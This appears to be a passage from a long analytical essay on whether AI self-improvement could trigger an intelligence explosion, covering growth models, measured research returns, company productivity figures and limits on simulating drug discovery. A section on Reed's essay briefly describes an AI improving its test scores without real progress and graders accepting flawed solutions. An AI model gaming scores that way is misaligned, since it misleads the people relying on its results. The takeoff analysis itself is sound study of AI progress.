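Intelligence now grows exponentially if k is 1, at a constant rate if k is 2, and as the square root of time if k is 3. Growth is slower for larger k, but it never stops. Ed Felten gets a similar result in a Princeton CITP post. If intelligence improves at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, it grows as T·log T, where T is time, and this is barely faster than linear growth. He finds it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, and concludes that Good was wrong to call the explosion unquestionable.

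If hardware also improves, so that computing power grows at a rate g, the AI's rate of work becomes c·I·e^(gt), and intelligence eventually grows exponentially at a rate of g/(k − 1) for any k above 1. With hardware that doubles in speed every two years, intelligence doubles every two years if k is 2 and every four years if k is 3. In a second post, which Gwern also quotes, Naam says his growth curves leave out Moore's law. His N² assumption therefore rules out an explosion on a fixed computer but allows steady exponential progress on computers that keep getting faster.

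Intel, Naam's favourite example, shows this kind of progress. It uses tens of thousands of people and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then help to design the next ones. The result was Moore's law, whose doubling time stayed roughly constant instead of shrinking. But Intel's chips could not do its engineers' jobs, so better chips did not give it more engineers. An AI that could do their work would remove that restriction. Intel's history is therefore a better guide to research that still depends on people than to fully automated research.

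### What Hertling and Gwern answered

William Hertling, another science-fiction writer, agrees with Naam that a hard takeoff, in which an AI becomes far superhuman within minutes or weeks, will not happen. His own reason is that ideas take time to test. Suppose the first human-level AI needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 possible improvements to test. If each takes 10 hours of training and 2 hours of testing, and there are too few computers to run many tests at once, one round takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. His estimate probably overstates the delay, since developers can try most ideas on small models first.

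He still expects a singularity, because AI can be copied. Once one computer can play chess better than any person, millions can. If computing power doubles every 18 months, an AI that needs 10,000 computers today will need about 100 in ten years and one in twenty, when the same number of computers could run 10,000 copies. At the recent rate for AI chips, whose performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, that 10,000-fold gain would take about 23 years. If better algorithms also made AI three times cheaper to run each year, it would take about six. Naam's exponent does not affect this argument, because a copy needs no new design.

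Gwern objects more directly to the use of complexity theory, because many of its famous results concern exact answers to the hardest possible cases. In the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through a set of cities, the known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. Yet researchers have solved a case with 85,900 cities exactly, and have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible length. This is a good objection to Naam's second post, where he cites the travelling salesman problem and exact quantum mechanics to suggest that intelligence might be exponentially difficult. It doesn't apply to the N² version of his argument, where he had already allowed for approximations.

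Gwern also points out that two machines facing the same exponent can differ in speed by several orders of magnitude because of better code or specialised chips. In the version of the model where each AI starts from scratch, with k = 2, AIs that worked ten times as fast as people of equal intelligence would still level off, but at 40 instead of 4. Gwern's point about resources is stronger. Naam asks how much more intelligence an AI gets from a fixed amount of computing, while Gwern asks how much more computing each doubling of intelligence takes. In the model with k = 2, the second doubling takes twice as long as the first and the third takes four times as long, so ten doublings take 1,023 times as long as one. If an AI could double its hardware at each stage, every doubling of intelligence would take the same time.

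On diminishing returns, Gwern also notes that Good and Vinge required only that intelligence end up well above the human level, not that it grow without limit. Small advantages can also be decisive in a contest. Chess champion Magnus Carlsen's Elo rating peaked at 2,882, while the program Komodo was rated about 3,358 in 2016. By the Elo formula, Komodo would score 94 percent against Carlsen in single games and, if there were no draws, would win 99.8 percent of five-game matches.

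These replies refute Naam's inference from "no hard takeoff" to no singularity "for quite a long time". They don't refute his main point, because neither writer shows that an AI with fixed hardware and strongly diminishing returns could become far superhuman within days. But Naam was wrong to expect little work on human-level AI. He thought companies had no incentive to build a machine with opinions of its own. Hertling replied that billions of dollars were already going into such work, through public projects like Europe's Human Brain Project and many smaller companies. AI companies' spending has since grown enormously, and that growth didn't depend on demand for sentient machines.

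### Measuring the returns to research

Economists have since replaced the unknown exponent with a quantity they can try to measure, called r. *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes the definition used by Tom Davidson, now at the non-profit Forethought: each time the total research effort to date doubles, the efficiency of AI software doubles r times. On fixed hardware, software progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if r is below 1.

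Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) derives this kind of condition from a standard model of economic growth:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Once AI can do the research, L equals C·A, where C is the computing power devoted to research, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting this gives

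dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, A grows faster than exponentially, and r is the ratio λ/β. In the version of Naam's model where earlier work counts, doubling the total work multiplies intelligence by 2^(1/k), so r is 1/k. His N² assumption gives an r of 0.5. The next table assumes fixed hardware, no duplicated work and a first doubling that takes six months.

| r | Equivalent k | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
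|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 times | 512 years |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | 1.19 times | 12 years |
| 1 | 1 | the same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.89 times | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.71 times | 1.7 years |

Small differences in r around 1 matter less than the word "threshold" suggests. With an r of 1.2, progress speeds up, but it still takes three years to make the software a thousand times more efficient. The speed of a takeoff also depends on how long the first doubling takes.

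Davidson's side expects r to be high enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns, and its *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* considers a software explosion more likely than not to accelerate. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports Davidson's suggestion of a thousandfold leap in capabilities within a year, while a study based on interviews with AI researchers put the speed-up at 2 to 20 times. If a thousandfold leap means ten doublings of efficiency, then for all ten to fit into a year, the first must take about five weeks if r is 1, or three and a half months if r is 2.

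Such a fast start is conceivable because the workforce could grow so much. Davidson says perhaps only dozens of people are behind the biggest innovations today, while a company could run thousands or millions of AI researchers. Some of their work would be duplicated, so if λ is 0.5, a thousand times as many researchers would make progress only about 32 times faster.

On the other side, economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last. According to economist Noah Smith's Noahpinion post *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, they estimated a model of self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. An explosion could still happen if the AI workforce grows quickly enough to compensate. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken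 by AI* (2026) reports that 23 of 25 surveyed experts thought automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but they may still consider one unlikely.

### Computing power for experiments

AI systems that do research need computers to test their ideas as well as to think. Epoch AI estimated that only 10 percent of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. By Amdahl's law, if experiments take half of the time in a research project and AI reduces the other half to nothing, the project finishes only twice as fast.

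Experiments limit research this strictly only if more thought can't replace them. Researchers with few chips might choose their experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. Economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure this in 2025 from how AI companies had divided their spending between staff and computing as relative prices changed. Researchers could readily replace computing in one version of their model, but hardly at all in another, which assumed that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), which Whitfill and Wu also worked on, calls the findings inconclusive. It suggests that companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing, or at least ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing,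 or both.

Training runs might also limit the loop. Gundlach and his colleagues found that much of the past gain from better algorithms appeared only in large models. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the worst case with the formula

capability = min(A, T)·T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T stays at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it to a million adds nothing more. In that case, automated researchers could discover wonderful algorithms and have to wait for bigger machines to use them.

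The loop could pay for those machines, because more capable AI earns more revenue, which buys more chips, which make the next AI more capable. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls the broadest version, in which AI also improves chip designs and chip factories, a full-stack explosion, and says it will very likely accelerate eventually. But it would be slower than the narrower versions because it involves construction. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

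AI may also speed up only part of the research. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a model trained by two processes, only one of which AI can improve. If the two use equal amounts of computing, making that one infinitely efficient only halves the total. Some improvements also have a low limit. For example, code that already runs a chip at 50 percent of its top speed can get at most twice as fast. The likely result is a growth spurt that ends when only problems AI cannot help with remain.

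### How short can a generation get?

If r is above 1, the growth equation predicts that A becomes infinite on a definite date. Nobody expects this literally, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that even approaching that point is harder than the equation suggests. The equation assumes that every improvement helps with the next one immediately, but developers have to design, train and test a model before it can help to build another. The paper calls this delay the generation time.

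If generation time has a minimum, only a finite number of generations can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite improvement, so capabilities cannot become infinite by any date, however large the improvements are. They could become infinite only if generations shortened fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described such a case in 1985. If AIs design the chips they run on and take two years to double their speed, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, and the speed would be infinite by the end of them.

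Now suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because factories need that long. Solomonoff's researchers reach the minimum after three doublings, and from then on chips get 16 times faster every year. With a minimum of one month, they get about 4,000 times faster every year. The minimum rules out a mathematical singularity, but most people would still call this growth an explosion. Phil Trammell makes a related point in a report for Epoch AI cited in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026). According to the report's title, limits on how much research can run in parallel "could delay a technological singularity" even after AI automates the research.

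### An estimate of the loop's strength in 2026

According to Cunningham and colleagues, AI progress would keep accelerating with the same number of people and the same amount of computing if the product of three numbers were greater than 1.

1. The return to research, which is Davidson's r. They estimate it by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research inputs. Both have roughly tripled each year, so r is about 1.
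2. The gain in capability from better algorithms, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Multiplying efficiency by e, or about 2.7, adds 6.5 points, so doubling it adds 4.5.
3. The gain in research effort from each point of capability, which nobody has measured well.

If r is 1, research effort has to double each time efficiency doubles to keep the pace constant. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore have reached the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

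The actual gain appears to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI helped programmers. By April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop does not yet sustain itself, although it seems to be getting stronger.

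This conclusion is less secure than it looks because estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates the paper lists, keeping the remaining numbers the same.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Research gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (Gundlach and colleagues, large models) | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times (Ho and colleagues, 2024) | 1.0 | 15% |
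| 3.5 times (Whitfill and colleagues, 2025) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times (Ho, 2026) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the threshold falls below 9 percent, and the loop would already sustain itself if Anthropic's staff were right about their productivity. But the inputs to research may also have grown faster recently, which would lower r. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

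Self-reported productivity is the least reliable number in the calculation. In a METR survey in early 2026, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Spread over the same 16 points, that is a gain of 2 to 4 percent per point, and the loop would have to be roughly four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam estimated 5 to 10 times in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (September 2026).

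Since 2014, Naam has come to expect that AI will at some point improve itself without human help, and he thinks it is already superhuman in narrow fields where a computer can check every answer, such as games and formal mathematics. He still expects diminishing returns to prevent a runaway unless there is a major conceptual breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think an acceleration is more likely in easily checked work than in general ability. Only some AI research is easy to check. A program can measure whether code runs faster, but judging which research direction is worth two years of work is much harder.

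### What the companies' own measurements show

Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code its engineers add per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. The increase shows how much the engineers use AI, but more code does not necessarily mean more research. A more relevant test compared Claude's decisions in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for models released in 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although Anthropic's own models did the rating. Naam points out that the company's chart contains no tasks that Claude completed entirely on its own.

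OpenAI reports more modest results. Without human help, its models completed 86 percent of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. They succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length had not clearly grown by July. Naam compares this with METR's time horizons. By Epoch AI's rule of thumb, the horizon doubles with every five points on the ECI. At 80 percent success, that would give GPT-6 Astra a horizon of about eleven hours and GPT-5.6 Sol about four hours, which is 16 times as long as OpenAI's figure.

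Naam's comparison is a useful warning against treating test results as measures of real work. But the tasks differ, as he says, and he compares a forecast for particular models with an average over whatever OpenAI's staff used. The 15-minute figure also measures how long AI can work alone, not how much it helps. An AI that needs correcting every 15 minutes could still make its user several times as fast. That speedup would count towards the threshold in Cunningham and colleagues' calculation, although the number of people available to correct the AI would limit the gain.

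The best evidence for an acceleration comes from Anthropic's unpublished data. Woodhouse reports in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that the company acknowledges its current pace of progress could be twice that of 2024–2025. METR examined the company's records and, according to Noahpinion, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. If both figures are right, progress without AI would have been 1.2 times as fast as before instead of twice as fast, so AI sped it up by a factor of about 1.7. That is well short of the fourfold gain Anthropic's staff reported. Amdahl's formula gives the same 1.7 if AI made just over half of the research process four times faster and left the rest unchanged.

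Outsiders cannot check this result because it depends on private data and on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index. The public index has risen at a steady rate since 2024, and Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. The result and the steady public trend could both be correct if Anthropic was catching up with or overtaking its competitors while the industry-wide record kept rising at the same rate.

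The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks a sudden jump is coming anyway. Models went from failing at four-digit addition in 2023 to solving famous open problems in mathematics three years later, and he argues that AI research is surprisingly similar to mathematics, because much of it consists of persistently trying many fairly easy ideas. But a computer can check a proof within minutes, whereas finding out whether an idea improves the largest models may take weeks on thousands of chips. Cunningham and colleagues also cite evidence that AI working alone to improve algorithms soon runs out of easy gains.

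## Could a very capable AI replace experiments with calculation?

AI researchers can run their experiments on computers, but drug researchers have to wait for cells to grow and for patients to get better or worse. Kurzweil's scientists could make a century of progress in an hour only if calculation eliminated nearly all of that waiting.

### What the optimists expect

In his 2024 book, Kurzweil expects simulated trials to supplement human trials at first and eventually replace most of them, cutting the time needed from years to days or hours. One narrow kind of simulated trial already exists. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted a simulator of type 1 diabetes as a substitute for animal tests of programs that control insulin pumps. It contains 300 virtual patients, each a set of equations for how sugar and insulin move through the body, with constants based on measurements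 of real people. The simulator works because blood sugar is easy to measure and physiologists had studied it for decades. Developers still had to test the pumps on people afterwards, and nobody has comparable equations for depression or most cancers.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, hopes to build a virtual cell within about ten years, probably starting with yeast. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he suggested that biologists could search for answers in the model and use the laboratory only to confirm them, which might make experimental work a hundred times faster.

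Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, relies less on simulation. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job, including inventing new methods and telling people or robots which experiments to run. He expects such AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He estimates that more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Some could have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, for 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many AIs could work on them at the same time.

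This is a reasonable argument, but it is easier to see in hindsight that a discovery was within reach, and the equally promising ideas that failed are mostly forgotten. Amodei also sets limits that Kurzweil does not. Experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat and adjust them to learn what they need, so he is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in one year. He adds that even if a treatment doubled the human lifespan, people might not be able to tell within the decade.

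### A ten-year drug programme

If a drug takes ten years to develop and calculation accounts for 30 percent of that time, making the calculation instantaneous saves three years. The other seven years, including trials in patients, remain, so development is only 1.43 times as fast. Amdahl's law describes the same limit in computing, where the part of a program that can't be split among processors limits how much adding processors can speed it up.

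Real savings can be even smaller. *Anthropic unveils Claude for Life Sciences* (Buntz, 2025) reports Anthropic's claim that the drug company Novo Nordisk used Claude to cut the time needed to write up a clinical study from more than ten weeks to ten minutes. Even if everyone else had been waiting for the document, ten weeks is only about 2 percent of ten years. Kurzweil cites Moderna's Covid vaccine as an example of fast computational biology because the company settled on the design in two days in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise the vaccine until 340 days later.

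Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Statisticians have a rule of thumb for the number of patients a trial needs in each of two groups:

n ≈ 16/d²

Here d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ. If d is 0.1, the trial needs 1,600 patients in each group, but if d is 1, it needs only 16. Much better drugs would therefore need much smaller trials. He thinks a very good drug could get through the whole process in about a year.

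Safety testing is harder to speed up. If a drug seriously harms one patient in a thousand, about 3,000 people have to take it for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case, however well the drug works. If the harm takes five years to appear, the trial has to last five years, unless researchers can find an earlier warning sign.

Running many programmes at once is a better answer. If companies ran ten times as many seven-year programmes in parallel, ten times as many drugs would arrive each year, though the first would still take seven years. Amodei's forecast is mostly about this kind of increase. But the extra trials would need far more patients unless the drugs were much better, and parallel work doesn't help when one trial depends on another's result.

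### Why knowing the laws of physics is not enough

A very capable AI would know every law of physics that matters in medicine, since textbooks contain them, but it would still have to work out what those laws imply for a particular molecule or cell. The time needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the size of the system. The approximations that are fast enough to use have errors that more computing power does not remove, such as the errors in band gaps calculated with the GW approximation.

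A superhuman AI might find better approximations, since chemists have already found some remarkable ones. But mathematics limits how much accuracy a given amount of computation can achieve, and for many problems even the best possible approximation may be too slow or too crude. Nobody has shown that this is true of the most important questions in medicine, though. AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of proteins without solving the physics of folding, so a problem that looks hopeless from first principles can have a good shortcut.

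Even a perfect method of calculation would not supply missing facts. The band gap of a real block of silicon depends on its temperature, its impurities and how regularly its atoms are arranged, and the laws of physics don't specify any of these. Patients vary much more, in their genes, past infections, gut bacteria and other medicines. As with the missing numbers in cell models, simulating every possibility would not show which one is true of a particular patient.

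### Learning without contact with the world

Tom Reed argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) that AI also needs real-world data to become good at a job, because models get good at what they can practise. Programmers left huge amounts of finished code on the internet, but for most other jobs the internet contains only descriptions and advice. Learning more from each example won't help if there are no relevant examples.

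Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because an AI confined to a data centre couldn't tell whether it was really improving. Even in programming, he notes, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a popular test. And some information, such as what customers will want, doesn't exist until a product reaches them. The essay's title refers to Goodhart's law, the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving its scores without learning to cure Alzheimer's disease.

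Pfizer's drug torcetrapib raised "good" cholesterol by about 70 percent and lowered the "bad" kind, and both changes usually go with fewer heart attacks. But in a trial of 15,000 people, more of those who took the drug died than of those who didn't, and Pfizer stopped the trial in 2006. An AI that designed drugs to improve cholesterol readings might have rated torcetrapib a success.

Reed's argument is weaker in chemistry, where a reliable calculation can sometimes check an answer. Meta's 140 million DFT results are training data that nobody had to measure. Reed counts Amodei among those who think that automating AI research would make other abilities easy to acquire. But the AI in Amodei's essay runs laboratory experiments, which is the kind of contact with the physical world that Reed says AI needs. They disagree mainly about how long that contact has to take. Reed thinks superintelligence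 is possible and doubts that the world will look normal in 50 years.

### Fewer, faster and easier experiments

AI could save a lot of time by choosing experiments better. Suppose a disease has 1,000 possible causes, and each experiment takes two weeks. A biologist who tests the causes one by one will need about 500 experiments on average, or 19 years. If each experiment instead rules out half of the remaining causes, ten experiments are enough, or 20 weeks. A thousand laboratories could also test every cause at once and finish in two weeks. Real experiments are noisier and seldom divide the possibilities so neatly, but even part of such a gain would save far more time than a faster computer would.

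Robots could make experiments cheaper and run them day and night. In 2023, researchers in Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new, partly because the software had analysed the X-ray measurements incorrectly. Checking the materials took people much longer than the robots had taken to make them.

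Researchers can also change the problem to suit what they can compute. Predicting what an arbitrary natural protein does is very hard, but an engineer can choose to build only proteins whose behaviour is easy to predict. In 2023, David Baker's group in Seattle used a learned model to design proteins that bind to five chosen targets, and about 19 percent of the designs worked in the laboratory. At that rate, a team that tests 20 designs has a 98.5 percent chance that at least one works, if the failures are independent. The calculation therefore doesn't have to be reliable as long as testing is cheap, but testing a drug on people is expensive.

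### Drug research while computers improved

New drugs became much more expensive to develop as computers became faster, which suggests that computing power was not the main thing drug research lacked. In 2012, Jack Scannell and his colleagues found that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950, an 80-fold fall. They called this Eroom's law, reversing the name in Moore's law. Over part of the same period, DNA sequencing became more than a billion times faster, and a chemist could make hundreds of times as many molecules in a year.

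This does not prove that computers failed to help. Scannell and his colleagues mainly blamed more cautious regulators, companies that spent too freely, and competition from cheap old drugs that already worked well. But they also suspected that the industry had relied too much on testing huge numbers of molecules against single proteins.

The decline has since stopped, at least on some measures. In 2020, Scannell and other colleagues reported that output per dollar had begun to rise again around 2010. They attributed much of this to better information for choosing which proteins to target, such as data on human genes. The FDA approved 50 new drugs in 2024, compared with 21 in 2010. The consulting firm Deloitte, which follows only the largest companies, found that the average cost of developing a drug rose from about $1.2 billion in 2010 to $2.2 billion in 2024, or by roughly 30 percent after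 inflation. Drug research has not improved nearly as fast as computers on either measure.

In 2016, Scannell and Jim Bosley offered an explanation that is directly relevant to simulation. Companies choose drugs by a score, such as a computer's prediction or a result in mice, that is only partly correlated with how well the drug works in people. The correlation, ρ, is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for none. If a company picks the best-scoring of N candidates, and both the scores and the true quality follow a bell curve, the expected quality of its choice is ρ times the expected highest score among N random draws. The table gives this expected quality in standard deviations above the average candidate.

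| Candidates screened | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

Raising the correlation from 0.4 to 0.5 helps more than screening ten times as many candidates. A company that screens a thousand molecules with a correlation of 0.8 does better than one that screens a million with a correlation of 0.5. Faster computers mostly increase the number of candidates a company can screen. Raising the correlation usually takes better knowledge of the disease in people, although a more accurate simulation would raise it too.

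### AI-designed drugs in patients

Phase 1 clinical trials mostly test whether a drug is safe, and phase 2 trials look for signs that it works. In 2024, Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the results for molecules that companies had discovered with AI. Of the 24 that had finished phase 1, 21 had succeeded, or about 88 percent, compared with a historical rate of 40 to 65 percent. Of the 10 that had finished phase 2, 4 had succeeded, which is about the usual rate. This suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that are safe and behave well in the body, but has not yet made them much better at predicting what will treat a disease. With only ten drugs, though, the true success rate in phase 2 could be as low as about 12 percent or as high as about 74 percent.

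Rentosertib has the most encouraging result of any drug that AI helped create from the beginning. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the protein to target and to design the molecule. A 12-week trial, published in 2025, enrolled 71 people with a fatal lung-scarring disease. At the end, the 18 patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. These groups are small, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety.

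Zasocitinib, a drug for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. Its designers at Nimbus Therapeutics used software from the company Schrödinger that estimates how tightly a molecule binds to a protein, partly by running molecular dynamics. Takeda, which bought the drug, announced in December 2025 that zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase 3 trials. This is good evidence that simulation can help find useful medicines, but the phase 3 trials alone took about two years.

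Other drugs have failed. BenevolentAI's treatment for eczema did not beat placebo in 2023. In 2025, Recursion dropped a drug for a disorder of blood vessels in the brain after early signs of benefit disappeared in longer follow-up. No drug designed by AI from the beginning had won approval by the end of 2025.

### The enzymes that Claude found

Anthropic set up its own biology laboratory in 2026 to test some of Amodei's ideas. It announced the first result in September, in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026). The team had asked Claude to look for new kinds of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe a search of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins.

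*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search ran for 21.5 hours without human help. AI agents collected about 200,000 clusters of the enzyme and sent 19 reports to the scientists. One agent noticed a repeating pattern "by eye" while reading the DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. CRISPR also has repeats, so the pattern might belong to a system that biologists could turn into a tool. Anthropic's scientists then showed in the laboratory that the repeats produce a set of separate short RNAs. They have not yet shown that the enzyme is active, and nobody knows what the system does. Amodei called the finding "preliminary", according to *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* (Hindustan Times).

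A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that he and his colleagues had been studying the same enzymes for four years. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says he found them in 2022 and that a 2023 patent application includes them. His group had not published its work, but had shared drafts and data with Claude while using it to write code and manuscripts. He worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. The company replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' conversations and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

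Scripps News' *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Mestre also told CNN he could not prove Anthropic had taken his work. He now thinks it more likely that the company's scientists gave the search more direction than they admit. Anthropic acknowledges that the enzyme was already known, as NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* points out, and claims only to have discovered the system of repeats around it. Mestre says his group had found the repeats more than a year earlier. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without seeing what instructions the agents had and what they did.

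Either way, the agents saved a lot of reading. Anthropic estimates that the same analysis would have taken an expert weeks or months. But the agents searched DNA that other people had collected and sequenced, and Yoon and colleagues say such databases double only every four years. If Mestre's account is right, he spotted the enzymes in 2022 without such agents and was still working out what they do four years later, which suggests that learning their function was slower than finding them.

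Laboratory work remains, and people do all of Anthropic's experiments, though the company is working on ways for AI agents to operate equipment safely. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots are not close to managing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.
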